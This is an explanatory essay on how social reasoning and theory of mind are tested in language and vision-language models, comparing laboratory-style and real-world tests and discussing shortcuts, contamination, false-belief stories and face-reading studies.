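# Laboratory-style and real-world tests of social reasoning in AI, and the confounds of each

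## The two kinds of test and what could make them mislead

Social reasoning means inferring what people see, know, want, feel or will do from their behaviour and situation. Researchers mostly test for it in language models, which take and produce text, and vision-language models, which also take pictures or video. The tests come in two broad kinds. Laboratory-style tests adapt psychology experiments, removing most of the context and varying a few chosen factors. Real-world tests use natural photographs, video, films or live interaction, and keep the context. The same model can do well on one kind and very badly on the other, and it isn't obvious which result to believe.

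Researchers can test one small ability, telling what someone is looking at, in either way. In a laboratory-style test, a researcher might seat a volunteer behind a table with four objects, ask the volunteer to look at the mug, take a photograph, and ask a model which object the person is looking at. The wall is blank, the lighting never changes, and the same four objects swap places in the next photograph. In a real-world test, the researcher might ask the same question about a photograph from the internet, such as one of a child leaning towards a cake at a birthday party.

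Random guessing gets the right answer on the tabletop photograph one time in four. A model's score is meaningful only if it beats this chance level by more than luck could explain. The main worry with the birthday photograph is a shortcut, which is a cue or rule that yields correct answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The cake is in the middle of the picture and children at parties look at cakes, so a model could answer "the cake" without using the child's eyes at all. The tabletop photograph has shortcuts too. A volunteer who looks at the mug will usually turn their whole head towards it, so a model can use the direction of the head and ignore the eyes. Some experimenters therefore photograph people whose eyes and head point in different directions.

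A confound is anything other than the ability under test that varies with the score and could explain it. Shortcuts are one kind, and familiarity is another. Familiarity is how closely a test item resembles something in the model's training data, from an exact copy to a broadly similar scene. The birthday photograph may well be in the model's training data, and thousands of very similar ones almost certainly are, which could raise its score. Confounds can also lower scores. Few people post pictures of a stranger staring at a stapler in front of a blank wall, so a model that fails the tabletop test may be struggling with an unusual kind of picture rather than with gaze.

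Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability that the testers say it measures. Ecological validity is how well a test's materials and tasks represent the situations to which its result is supposed to apply. A photograph's origin guarantees neither, though it's a reasonable rough guess that a test using the tabletop photograph has more construct validity and one using the birthday party photograph has more ecological validity.

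Following someone's gaze takes modest social reasoning. Working out that a child wants a cake, or doesn't know it is for her brother, takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. Psychologists have trouble measuring this even in people. In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point to a well-known test in which people match words for feelings to photographs of eyes. Critics say it measures emotion recognition, not theory of mind. Wang and colleagues also cite a review of 220 measures for children, 75.5% of which covered only beliefs and left out other mental states, such as desires and emotions. Tests that have such problems with children will also have them with models, and models may use new shortcuts as well.

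### A real photograph can be a controlled one

A test can be laboratory-style in some respects and realistic in others, as an experiment from the 1940s shows. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the psychologist Egon Brunswik describes testing what people can tell about a stranger from a face. He used photographs of 46 real soldiers who were studying at the University of California, all wearing the same clothing and standing at attention, with the camera distance and lighting held fixed. He showed only the heads to 25 psychology students who had never met the soldiers, and compared the students' judgments with the ratings that the soldiers, who knew each other well, had given one another.

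The faces varied naturally, but nearly everything else was controlled. The students' judgments of intelligence had practically no correlation with the soldiers' own ratings, and their judgments of energy and likability correlated with those ratings at about .35. Yet the students' judgments of different traits correlated with each other at between .6 and .85, far more than most of the soldiers' ratings did. For example, they judged faces they found pleasant to be clever as well. People therefore take shortcuts too, which matters when a model is compared with a human score.

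The answer key was also unreliable. Any two soldiers' ratings of their comrades' intelligence agreed, on average, at only .33. The "right" answer about a soldier's character, or about a child at a party whom nobody asked, is somebody's opinion. With the tabletop photograph, the experimenter knows the right answer because the experimenter told the volunteer where to look.

Tests vary on several separate scales. One is whether the material is natural or artificial. Another is how much context it comes with. A feature film has actors and a script, and is as artificial as anything in a laboratory, but it gives the viewer two hours of context. A third is whether the items are new or already published. A snapshot that someone took last week and never posted is new, while a classic laboratory picture may have been on the web for twenty years. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial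 Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for models that handle images, note that many items in recent expert-level tests come from exams, textbooks or widely available web pages, and that outsiders can't inspect what the models trained on. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination, and testers can often only estimate it afterwards.

The last scale runs from answering questions about other people to dealing with them. A model might describe a quarrel perfectly and still handle its own part in one badly. Most tests are at the answering end. According to Wang and colleagues, one review found that 17 of 23 classic theory-of-mind measures made the test-taker an onlooker, and a survey of 21 papers on AI found that 12 did the same with the model, while only three made it an active participant.

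### The older dispute in psychology

Psychologists argued about all this for decades before there were any models to test, and their arguments carry over surprisingly well, though not completely.

Brunswik criticized what he called systematic design, in which the experimenter varies one variable in regular steps and holds everything else constant. He thought this disrupts the natural relations between variables. Sometimes it forces variables to change together. If an observer compares two lines at the same distance, the longer line always casts the longer image on the retina, so nobody can tell whether the observer is judging the line or the image. At other times it separates things that normally go together. In his own experiment, every soldier wore the same clothes, which removed any link between how people dress and what they are like.

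People judge the size of an object fairly well at any distance, using many cues. Brunswik illustrated the damage that removing cues can do by reworking data from an earlier experiment, in which ten observers judged sizes while the experimenter took the cues away. On his scale, 1 means that the judgment follows the object's real size and 0 means that it follows the size of the image on the retina. With one eye closed, the observers scored .88 in normal conditions, .79 when they looked through tubes that narrowed the view, .74 in twilight, .52 with dim squares in a darkroom, and .15 once a chin rest stopped their heads from moving. With both eyes open, they still scored .67 at that last step. The cues could substitute for one another, and performance collapsed only when the last of them was gone.

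A photograph in which the eyes are the only cue to gaze tests whether a model can use them. A model that fails might still do well enough in ordinary scenes by using heads, hands and objects in the scene. But ordinary scenes can't show which of these cues the model is using, or how it will perform when they conflict. Brunswik preferred to start with lifelike conditions and remove things, rather than start with a single cue and add more. That seems right if the aim is to learn what an ability depends on.

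Brunswik also complained that psychologists took care to recruit enough people but showed them too few situations. One study of judging intelligence from photographs had 63 judges and only 12 photographs. Another writer repeated a newspaper story about a crowd that had just two people to judge, and failed to tell which was a railroad president and which was a criminal when both sat on a stage. Brunswik suspected that situations differ from one another more than people do, so he wanted a separate margin of error for each. In his own experiment, the standard error for one correlation between judged traits was .09 across the 46 photographs and .04 across the 25 judges, though he calculated the correlation slightly differently in the two cases. The same problem arises when testing AI, because even ten thousand answers about twelve pictures are little evidence of how a model would judge a thirteenth.

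Brunswik's remedy was representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) defines it as sampling stimuli at random from the environment, or creating stimuli that preserve the environment's properties. In a passage reproduced by the Brunswik Society (2022), Brunswik added that such a sample also includes the occasional major failures, when normally reliable cues mislead. A set of internet photographs only partly meets this standard, because it samples what people choose to post, such as birthdays and posed smiles, rather than what they see in the course of a day.

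Ulric Neisser made the case more bluntly in the 1970s. He wrote that the materials of cognitive psychology were "abstract, discontinuous, and only marginally real". In a 1978 talk, he accused memory researchers of a "thundering silence" on the things people wonder about, such as why they remember so little of early childhood.

One reply, from Douglas Mook in 1983, was that many experiments don't try to resemble life and shouldn't have to. An experimenter may want to know whether something can happen, or may test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. Mook's best example was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which had a choice between artificial mothers made of wire and of terry cloth. If infants loved their mothers only for food, they should have clung to whichever one fed them, but they didn't. The experiment refuted that theory, and the result holds outside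 the laboratory even though wild monkeys never encounter such mothers.

In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) criticized Neisser for, in their view, confusing how lifelike a method is with how widely its results apply. Ideally a study would have both qualities, but if they had to choose, they preferred a contrived method with general results to a lifelike one with narrow results. They ridiculed some of the lifelike studies, including one in which a woman estimated how often various things had happened on her 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia and did better than people who hadn't gone. They argued that real situations differ in so many uncontrolled ways that a result from one may not hold in the next.

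One example in favor of laboratory-style tests is the finding that people can hold fewer words in mind when the words take longer to say. Other researchers noticed that the Welsh names for digits take longer to say than the English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests but not on other parts, and the results matched. They could apply the finding outside the laboratory because there was an explanation of why it occurs. Many AI results are only scores on contrived tests, with no account of how the model got them, so they can't be extended beyond the laboratory in this way.

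Some general evidence suggests that laboratory findings about people hold outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports that in 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement. This evidence is less useful for AI. When a person passes a tabletop gaze test, psychologists already know how people with the same sort of mind follow gaze in everyday life. They have no such background knowledge for a model, so someone has to check the link between its test score and its everyday performance.

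### What "ecological validity" leaves out

By 2020, people were using the phrase "ecological validity" to criticize experiments. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) points out that Brunswik used it more narrowly, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. In that sense, the ecological validity of head direction would be how well it predicts what people are looking at. Later writers confused this with representative design, and then with the general idea that experiments should be more like real life. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more accepting of changes in what words mean, but it also warns against using the term as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" for other people's.

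Holleman and colleagues' sharper objection is that nobody defines "natural" or "complex". A blurry striped patch, of the sort vision scientists use, is mathematically simpler than a photograph of zebras, but it looks strange to someone who has never seen such a patch. They study gaze themselves, and they would replace the topic of "real-world attention" with studies of attention in one stated context at a time, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room. (In the cake-baking study, the partners seldom looked at each other.) This is also good advice for reading AI scores, because a test can show that a system names the object of attention in posed indoor photographs, but not that it understands people in the real world.

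Researchers who now argue for natural material accept much of this. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, call an experiment more naturalistic when it covers more of the natural variation over which a theory should hold. They want to extend simple experiments, not replace them, because behaviour sometimes changes in kind outside the simple version. People who searched for objects in a virtual home later recalled them better than people who were told to memorise them. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials over several weeks to get two-thirds of the answers right in a standard two-choice task, but mice exploring a maze with 63 junctions learned the way to a reward after finding it about ten times. Carvalho and Lampinen put the difference at roughly a thousandfold, but say the two rates may not be directly comparable.

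In their most striking example, 10% of participants given a written version of the footbridge dilemma said they would push one person to his death to save five, while 65% did so in virtual reality. When the choice was whether to pull a switch to divert a trolley, the figures were 40% and 55%. As evidence for natural testing, this comparison is confounded, because the headset changed both the material and the task, from saying what one would do to doing it. The results therefore don't show that the written answers were wrong.

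Carvalho and Lampinen also argue that simplicity can make a test harder to interpret, contrary to the usual argument for it, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour in a very simple task. In one line of work, people learned responses to two or three objects, and ordinary reward learning explained the results as well as a mixture of habit and short-term memory did. Adding a few more objects let experimenters distinguish the two explanations. More variety can therefore make a test more informative, provided the experimenter knows what is varying.

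*Unjustified Generalization*, a critique of how psychologists apply laboratory findings, describes many experiments as existence proofs. They show that one thing can cause another under tightly controlled conditions, but not how much of what happens outside the lab is due to that cause. Its example is stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their test scores. The effect appears to be smaller the more closely the studies resemble real high-stakes exams.

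If a model passes the tabletop test when shortcuts are ruled out, it can follow a gaze, but the result doesn't show how often it will do so in a crowded kitchen. If it fails, the cause may be difficulty following the gaze, the odd picture or the wording of the question. With the birthday photographs, a model may pass only because it recognized the cake, or fail because a face was blurred or the answer key was wrong. We therefore need to ask what a pass or a failure lets us conclude in each design.

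## Written stories adapted from false-belief experiments

Most research on theory of mind in language models has used short stories about somebody who is mistaken. Psychologists devised these false-belief tasks in the 1980s to find out at what age children understand that another person can believe something untrue. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put the age at four to six.

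In the unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while another person is away. For example, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Where does David think the wine is when he gets back? The correct answer is the garage. In the unexpected-contents task, a container has the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag that she has never seen before and can't see into. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she reads the label. What does she believe is in the bag? The correct answer is chocolate.

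David has to be wrong about where the wine is, because otherwise a model could answer correctly by reporting its actual location and ignoring what he believes. But if a test had only false-belief stories, a model could succeed by always naming the old location, or whatever is on a container's label. Testers therefore add true-belief controls, which use nearly the same words but have the character know the facts. If David watches Marta move the wine to the fridge, the right answer is the fridge. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the true-belief story as a baseline to help explain failures, because a model that gets this story wrong may not have followed what happened.

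### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In the best-known test of this kind, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave eleven models 40 tasks, newly written so that the models couldn't have memorized the wording. The research assistant who wrote them didn't know the hypothesis. Each task had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four, which swapped popcorn and chocolate, for example. According to PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), the prompts covered both what was really in a bag and what the character believed was in it.

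Each task had 16 prompts, and a model got credit only if it answered all 16 correctly. A model choosing between two words at random would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts. The oldest models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) solved 20%. In the published version (2024), GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks don't measure it in people.

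Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded in 2023 by making small changes to the tasks. In one version the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. Kosinski replied, as quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and designed eight true-belief scenarios that GPT-3-davinci-003 failed. His complaint about the sample size is fair, but he also concedes that the transparent bag is a true-belief control, and a model that fails those controls gets no credit under his own scoring. GPT-3-davinci-003 also failed 80% of Kosinski's tasks, so the two men's results for that model are compatible. They disagree over how to interpret GPT-4.

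Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a broader set of stress tests, published in 2024, and again found that models failed on altered items. They attributed the earlier successes to shallow rules of thumb. In one story, a newly hired engineer finds a hard drive labeled "video files" that contains audio files, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The right answer is that she believes her boss.

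Ullman had assumed that people would find such changes trivial. James Strachan and colleagues tested this in 2024, as part of a large comparison of models with people on published tests and new items. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, although Keller and Eisenmann note that the published items were probably in its training data. People did worse on altered stories like Ullman's than on the originals, and the models did much worse than people. Ullman's point still holds, but the alterations are not trivial for people. Ullman reports this result himself in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025).

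### What a failure on an altered story shows

GPT-3.5's wrong answer about the transparent bag, "chocolate," is the right answer to the original story. It is also what one would expect from a model that has learned a template in which people believe labels.

People make errors of this kind as well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two without noticing that it should be Noah, yet nobody concludes that they don't know the story. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use this example against what they call the robustness strategy, the argument that a model lacks an ability because its success doesn't carry over to altered tasks. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor should become less confident that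 the student can do arithmetic, but only if a missing ability is the best explanation for the failure. Sometimes another explanation is better. For instance, models have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks of several letters, which is more like bad eyesight than bad counting.

This is a good argument against concluding that a model has no theory of mind, but it gives less support to the original result. If a model answers the altered story by relying on the familiar one, it may well have answered the familiar one in the same way, and its success there would then be only weak evidence of theory of mind. When people fail to notice that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah, we excuse the mistake because we have plenty of other evidence that they know about Noah. For GPT-3.5, the standard stories were a large part of the evidence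 for theory of mind.

Before concluding that a model is following a template, it is worth testing whether it connects transparency with seeing, since failing to do so may also explain its errors. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues (2025), who spelled out such implications in Ullman's stories and found that many of the errors went away. They take this to mean that the models had trouble with the physical world, not with beliefs. That seems only partly right, because working out what someone can see is itself social reasoning, and spelling it out removes part of what the test measures. A cleaner check would be to ask separately whether the popcorn is visible from outside the bag. If a model answers yes but still answers that Sam expects chocolate, the error can't be due to not knowing that the plastic is see-through.

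The other explanation is that the story misleads. Children usually watch these tasks acted out with dolls, and can ignore whatever seems unimportant. But in a written story, every detail is there because somebody chose to mention it. Hu and colleagues cite a transparent-bag story which adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. A reader may infer from this detail that Sam must be relying on the label. The hard-drive story gives a stronger hint, because it introduces the label with the words "yet, confusingly", which strongly suggests that somebody will be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to such hints.

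Rewriting a story should help show whether a model failed because the wording misled it or because it was following a template. If the model answers correctly once the hint words are removed, they probably misled it. If it still names the label in a dozen neutral wordings, and people given the same wordings don't, a template is the better explanation. The rewritten stories also have to stay short. Hu and colleagues warn that when testers make items harder to pass, they add task demands, meaning requirements other than the ability being tested, such as keeping track of more characters or understanding unusual words.

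### How different a new story has to be

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that testing a model on a minor variation of a story from its training data, such as one that changes David's name to Daniel, might count as contamination. They call the amount of novelty a test needs a "murky theoretical question". They add that prior exposure and phrasing also affect people's scores, so it would be unreasonable to require that a model's performance not depend on its training data at all.

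Changing the names and objects in a story rules out the possibility that a model answered correctly by memorizing the wording, but it may still have memorized the plot, in which someone leaves, something moves, and the answer is the first place mentioned. To rule that out, the tester has to change the order of events, or change what the character saw so that the usual answer becomes wrong, as Kosinski's controls do.

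*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program that varies the plots of false-belief stories. It fixes a few key events, such as who meets whom and who leaves unseen, and fills in the rest at random. GPT-4 (2023) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) both scored 100% on the exact classic story, in which Sally leaves a toy on a bed and Anne hides it. On random stories of the same length, five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. The drop can't be due to length, but the random stories are odd as well as new, with characters wandering in and out of numbered rooms for no reason. Twelve students averaged 96% on the program's stories, so the oddness had little effect on people's scores.

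Getachew and Saparov also used stories with 100 events, and paired questions about beliefs with questions about the same events that didn't mention beliefs. For example, "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" has the same answer as "When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?" Most models did better on the version without beliefs, which suggests that following a long story wasn't their only difficulty. On the belief questions, GPT-5.4, tested in March 2026, scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4. Some wrong answers weren't mistakes about beliefs. In other long stories, R1 often ran out of space while retracing the events, and GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information.

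In 2025, Sclar and colleagues generated stories on which GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. But they searched for stories that models would get wrong, so these scores don't estimate how the models would do on new stories in general.

New test items also become familiar to models over time. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a company updates its model on the specific items the model failed. They compare this to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds an entry after each mistake, so its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply. Outsiders can't detect training away in a closed model, because its training data and updates are secret, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and that don't change.

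In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights are public. They used 12 stories in which an object is moved, with 16 versions of each. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, the order in which the story mentioned the two places, and whether the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the". For each version, they recorded which place the model gave the higher probability as the next word. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably took account of what the character knew. The best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, chose correctly 74.5% of the time. The average was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The 613 people tested, who read one story each, chose correctly 82.7% of the time.

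The 41 open-weight models are small by current standards, and the newest closed models might do much better. Open weights also only partly solve the problem of contamination, since just some of these models have public training data as well. The stories date from 2023, so the later models could have been trained on them, but that would have raised the scores, which are low.

Both models and people were more likely to name the old location after "David thinks" than after "David looks for", perhaps because we tend to say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect it isn't so. This habit leads to the right answer in a false-belief story, even if the reader ignores what David saw, but to the wrong answer in a true-belief control. The wording affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what David had seen made a much bigger difference to people than to any of the models.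 A test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks" could not have separated these two effects.

### Stating a belief and using it

Knowing what someone believes is useful mostly for predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these two abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models are asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Four of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human annotators accepted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. The two models from 2025 are later additions to the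 paper. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model (year of release) | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

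Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer a mental state but often don't apply it. In one transcript, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. This is an egocentric error, because the model answered from its own view instead of the neighbor's. Models could often apply the belief when reminded of their own answer about the character's awareness. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behavior but only to 42.2% on judgment.

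The high scores in the first column deserve some suspicion. The main character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model biased toward answering "no" would score well whether or not it understood the stories. This may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Adding true-belief versions, in which Mary opens the can first, would distinguish this bias from understanding.

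The last column has the opposite problem. A model that scores 15% on a two-way question is consistently choosing the wrong answer rather than guessing, possibly because it takes "reasonable" to mean that buying moldy chips is a good idea. Some of the gap between columns may therefore come from how the questions are worded. The behaviour question is less open to this objection, and even GPT-5 answered it wrong about a third of the time.

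### The same answers or the same reasoning

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching those answers by the same computation. They imagine an engineer who hears that children show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror, and who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test without recognizing itself. In their view, the favorable and unfavorable results can both be correct, because most of the favorable ones concern matching answers and most of the unfavorable ones concern matching computations.

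As with the Welsh digits, knowing what produced a result makes it easier to say where else it will hold, so right answers alone may not be enough, even for practical purposes.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o uses a single causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They ran GPT-4o in November 2024 on a simple world in which a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the man has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions of which container he would open came closest to those of a rule-based model that takes account of beliefs, desires and effort. The test was fairly easy, since "the box" is the right prediction 85% of the time.

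They then moved every case to a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90, and with action and romance replacing apples and oranges. If GPT-4o used one abstract model of minds, its answers in the two settings should have matched almost perfectly, but its predictions of actions correlated at only .48. When it inferred mental states from actions, its answers correlated at .78 for beliefs and .18 for desires.

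The two worlds are logically equivalent, but waiting an extra 85 minutes may not be comparable to crossing a room. Muchovej and colleagues report no human scores, and people might not be perfectly consistent either. Their last result is harder to explain away because it compares GPT-4o only with itself. Within a single world, GPT-4o sometimes inferred beliefs and desires from an action, but would have predicted a different action from those same beliefs and desires.

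Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal computations of two open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They used pairs of nearly identical stories. In one pair, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has left or while she watches. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text, the researchers inserted the head's output from one story into the model's run on the other and measured how far the answer shifted.

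Two groups of heads stood out. One, in the middle layers, detects whether Alice's belief no longer matches the facts. The other, in later layers, retrieves the name of the street. Surprisingly, the middle group does the same job when no belief is involved. It responds to a photograph of the truck taken before the move, and to computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at .76 with the pattern for photographs and at .87 with the pattern for code. The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories and added it to 22 of these heads during belief stories. It pushed the answers towards the other street slightly more strongly than the signal from belief stories did. Transfer was weaker in other directions. For example, the belief signal had only 36% as much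 effect on the code tasks as the signal extracted from code.

This counts against the idea that the models had memorized false-belief stories, since Python programs don't contain any. It also undermines the usual interpretation of passing a false-belief test. Psychologists use out-of-date photographs as a control because they involve no mind, and one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialization in the models, though they caution that they used only three simple story templates and that belief-specific circuits may exist elsewhere.

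Treating a belief as a record that can go out of date is a legitimate but small part of theory of mind, and people may well do something similar. The model still has to work out whether Alice saw the truck leave, and the signal for "out of date" doesn't explain how it does that. Sahin and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found a separate signal in language models for whether one character can observe another's actions. Ullman's transparent bag similarly tests whether a model can infer what Sam knows from what is in front of her.

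## Published test pictures that models may have seen in training

A tester who suspects that a model has memorized a false-belief story can write a new one in minutes. New photographs are harder to make, so researchers often show models the same pictures that psychologists have used for decades to test people. Many of these pictures are on the web, some with the correct answers beside them.

### Four kinds of familiarity

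Suppose a test shows a photograph of a woman's eyes and asks which of four words describes her feelings, and the right answer is "worried". A model could be familiar with this item in four ways, some of which matter more than others.

A model may have trained on the exact photograph used in a test, but without the test's answer. If the test shows only the eyes from a magazine portrait, the training data may include the rest of the face, or the article about why the woman pictured was worried. The model then has clues that people taking the test don't have.

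A model may have trained on a test photograph together with its answer, for example from a paper that reprints the test. This is the most serious case because the model only has to recognize the picture, so a right answer is no evidence that it can read faces.

A model may have learned about an experiment in training without having seen the particular test picture. Someone who has read about optical illusions knows that when a puzzle asks which of two lines is longer, they are usually the same length. Similarly, a model trained on hundreds of papers about a test of feelings may have learned which words tend to be right.

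Finally, the model may have seen many similar pictures, in this case other worried faces. People also learn to read faces from examples, but the model may do much worse on faces unlike those it trained on, and the score doesn't measure that.

Familiarity with a picture can also cause wrong answers. If the tester edits the photograph so that the woman looks relaxed, a model that recalls the original will still answer "worried". Altered pictures are therefore one of the main ways to detect recall, although a model can also fail on them for other reasons.

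### Reading the mind in the eyes

The example resembles the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1997 and revised in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around the eyes, cut from magazines, each with four words to choose from. Critics call it a test of emotion recognition. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues point out in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (2024) that nobody knows what the people in the magazines were thinking.

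In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) gave the test to GPT-4o in August and September 2024, 25 times with the photographs upright and 25 times with them upside down. They also tested 51 people, who each saw some pictures upright and some upside down. People find upside-down faces harder to read, and psychologists have long used this effect to study how we process faces. GPT-4o did better than people on the upright faces but worse than they did on the upside-down ones.

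The study reports the effect of inversion as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) for upright faces divided by the odds for inverted faces. For people it was 1.99, about what a fall in accuracy from 75% to 60% would produce. For GPT-4o it was 11.67, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the people saw a mixture of upright and inverted faces while each of GPT-4o's runs had only one kind. OpenAI also warns that its models have trouble with rotated images in general, so some of the drop may not be specific to faces.

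GPT-4o may have done well on the upright faces because it had seen them before. Papers have cited the test more than 8,000 times, so its photographs and answer words could easily be in the training data. A memorized picture might also be harder to recognize upside down, which would fit the large drop.

To check this, Strachan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kim and colleagues' multiracial version of the test, a set of 37 color photographs. It came out in April 2024, after the October 2023 training cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o 200 times for each orientation and tested 400 people. GPT-4o was again more accurate than people on upright faces and less accurate on inverted ones, where its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing while people's stayed above it. GPT-4o's mistakes were also very consistent from run to run. For example, it regularly mistook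 inverted threatening faces for scared ones, while people who misread those faces usually called them angry.

The replication makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had memorized the new test's answers, but it doesn't rule this out as firmly as Strachan and colleagues suggest. The photographs, which are stills from videos of actors in Boston, were online well before the paper was, so its publication date can't settle whether the model saw them in training. Kim and colleagues put them on TestMyBrain.org, a public website, where more than 9,000 people took the finished test in 2020 and 2021. A program that collects web pages for training data would probably have missed pictures inside an interactive test, and would be even less likely to find the answers. Strachan and colleagues also tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is newer than the paper, so their argument assumes that OpenAI's cutoff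 date also applies to later updates.

The new test takes all its answer words from the original, and its photographs show actors posing those words. Kim and colleagues selected photographs partly because people's scores on them tracked their scores on the original test. Half of one test correlates with half of the other at about .40, close to the .44 between two halves of the same test. Psychologists want a replacement to match the original this closely, but the similarity also means that a model familiar with the original's vocabulary gets the same help with both.

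The upside-down faces limit that worry. GPT-4o scored much lower on them than on upright faces, although the answer words were the same, so it must have been using something in the upright faces and not the words alone. A big drop on altered pictures also needn't mean memorization, since this one occurred on photographs that GPT-4o had probably never seen. Strachan and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that training data contain far more upright faces than inverted ones.

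GPT-4o was also more accurate on White faces than on non-White faces, while the 400 people showed no significant difference. The non-White photographs don't appear to be harder. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, participants of European descent scored 4.2 percentage points higher on the non-European faces than on the European ones, and participants of other backgrounds scored 7.2 points higher. GPT-4o may have trained on fewer non-White faces, or on worse descriptions of them, though the study didn't test either explanation. The AI results cover only one model from 2024, and a model from late 2026 might perform quite differently on both inverted and non-White faces.

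### Picture cards with well-known stories

The Thematic Apperception Test, which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan devised in the 1930s, is even more exposed to this problem. A psychologist shows someone a card with an ambiguous scene, such as a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun, asks for a story about it, and looks for the person's motives and conflicts in the story. Books and papers have discussed the standard cards for ninety years, so a model could build a thoughtful story out of published interpretations.

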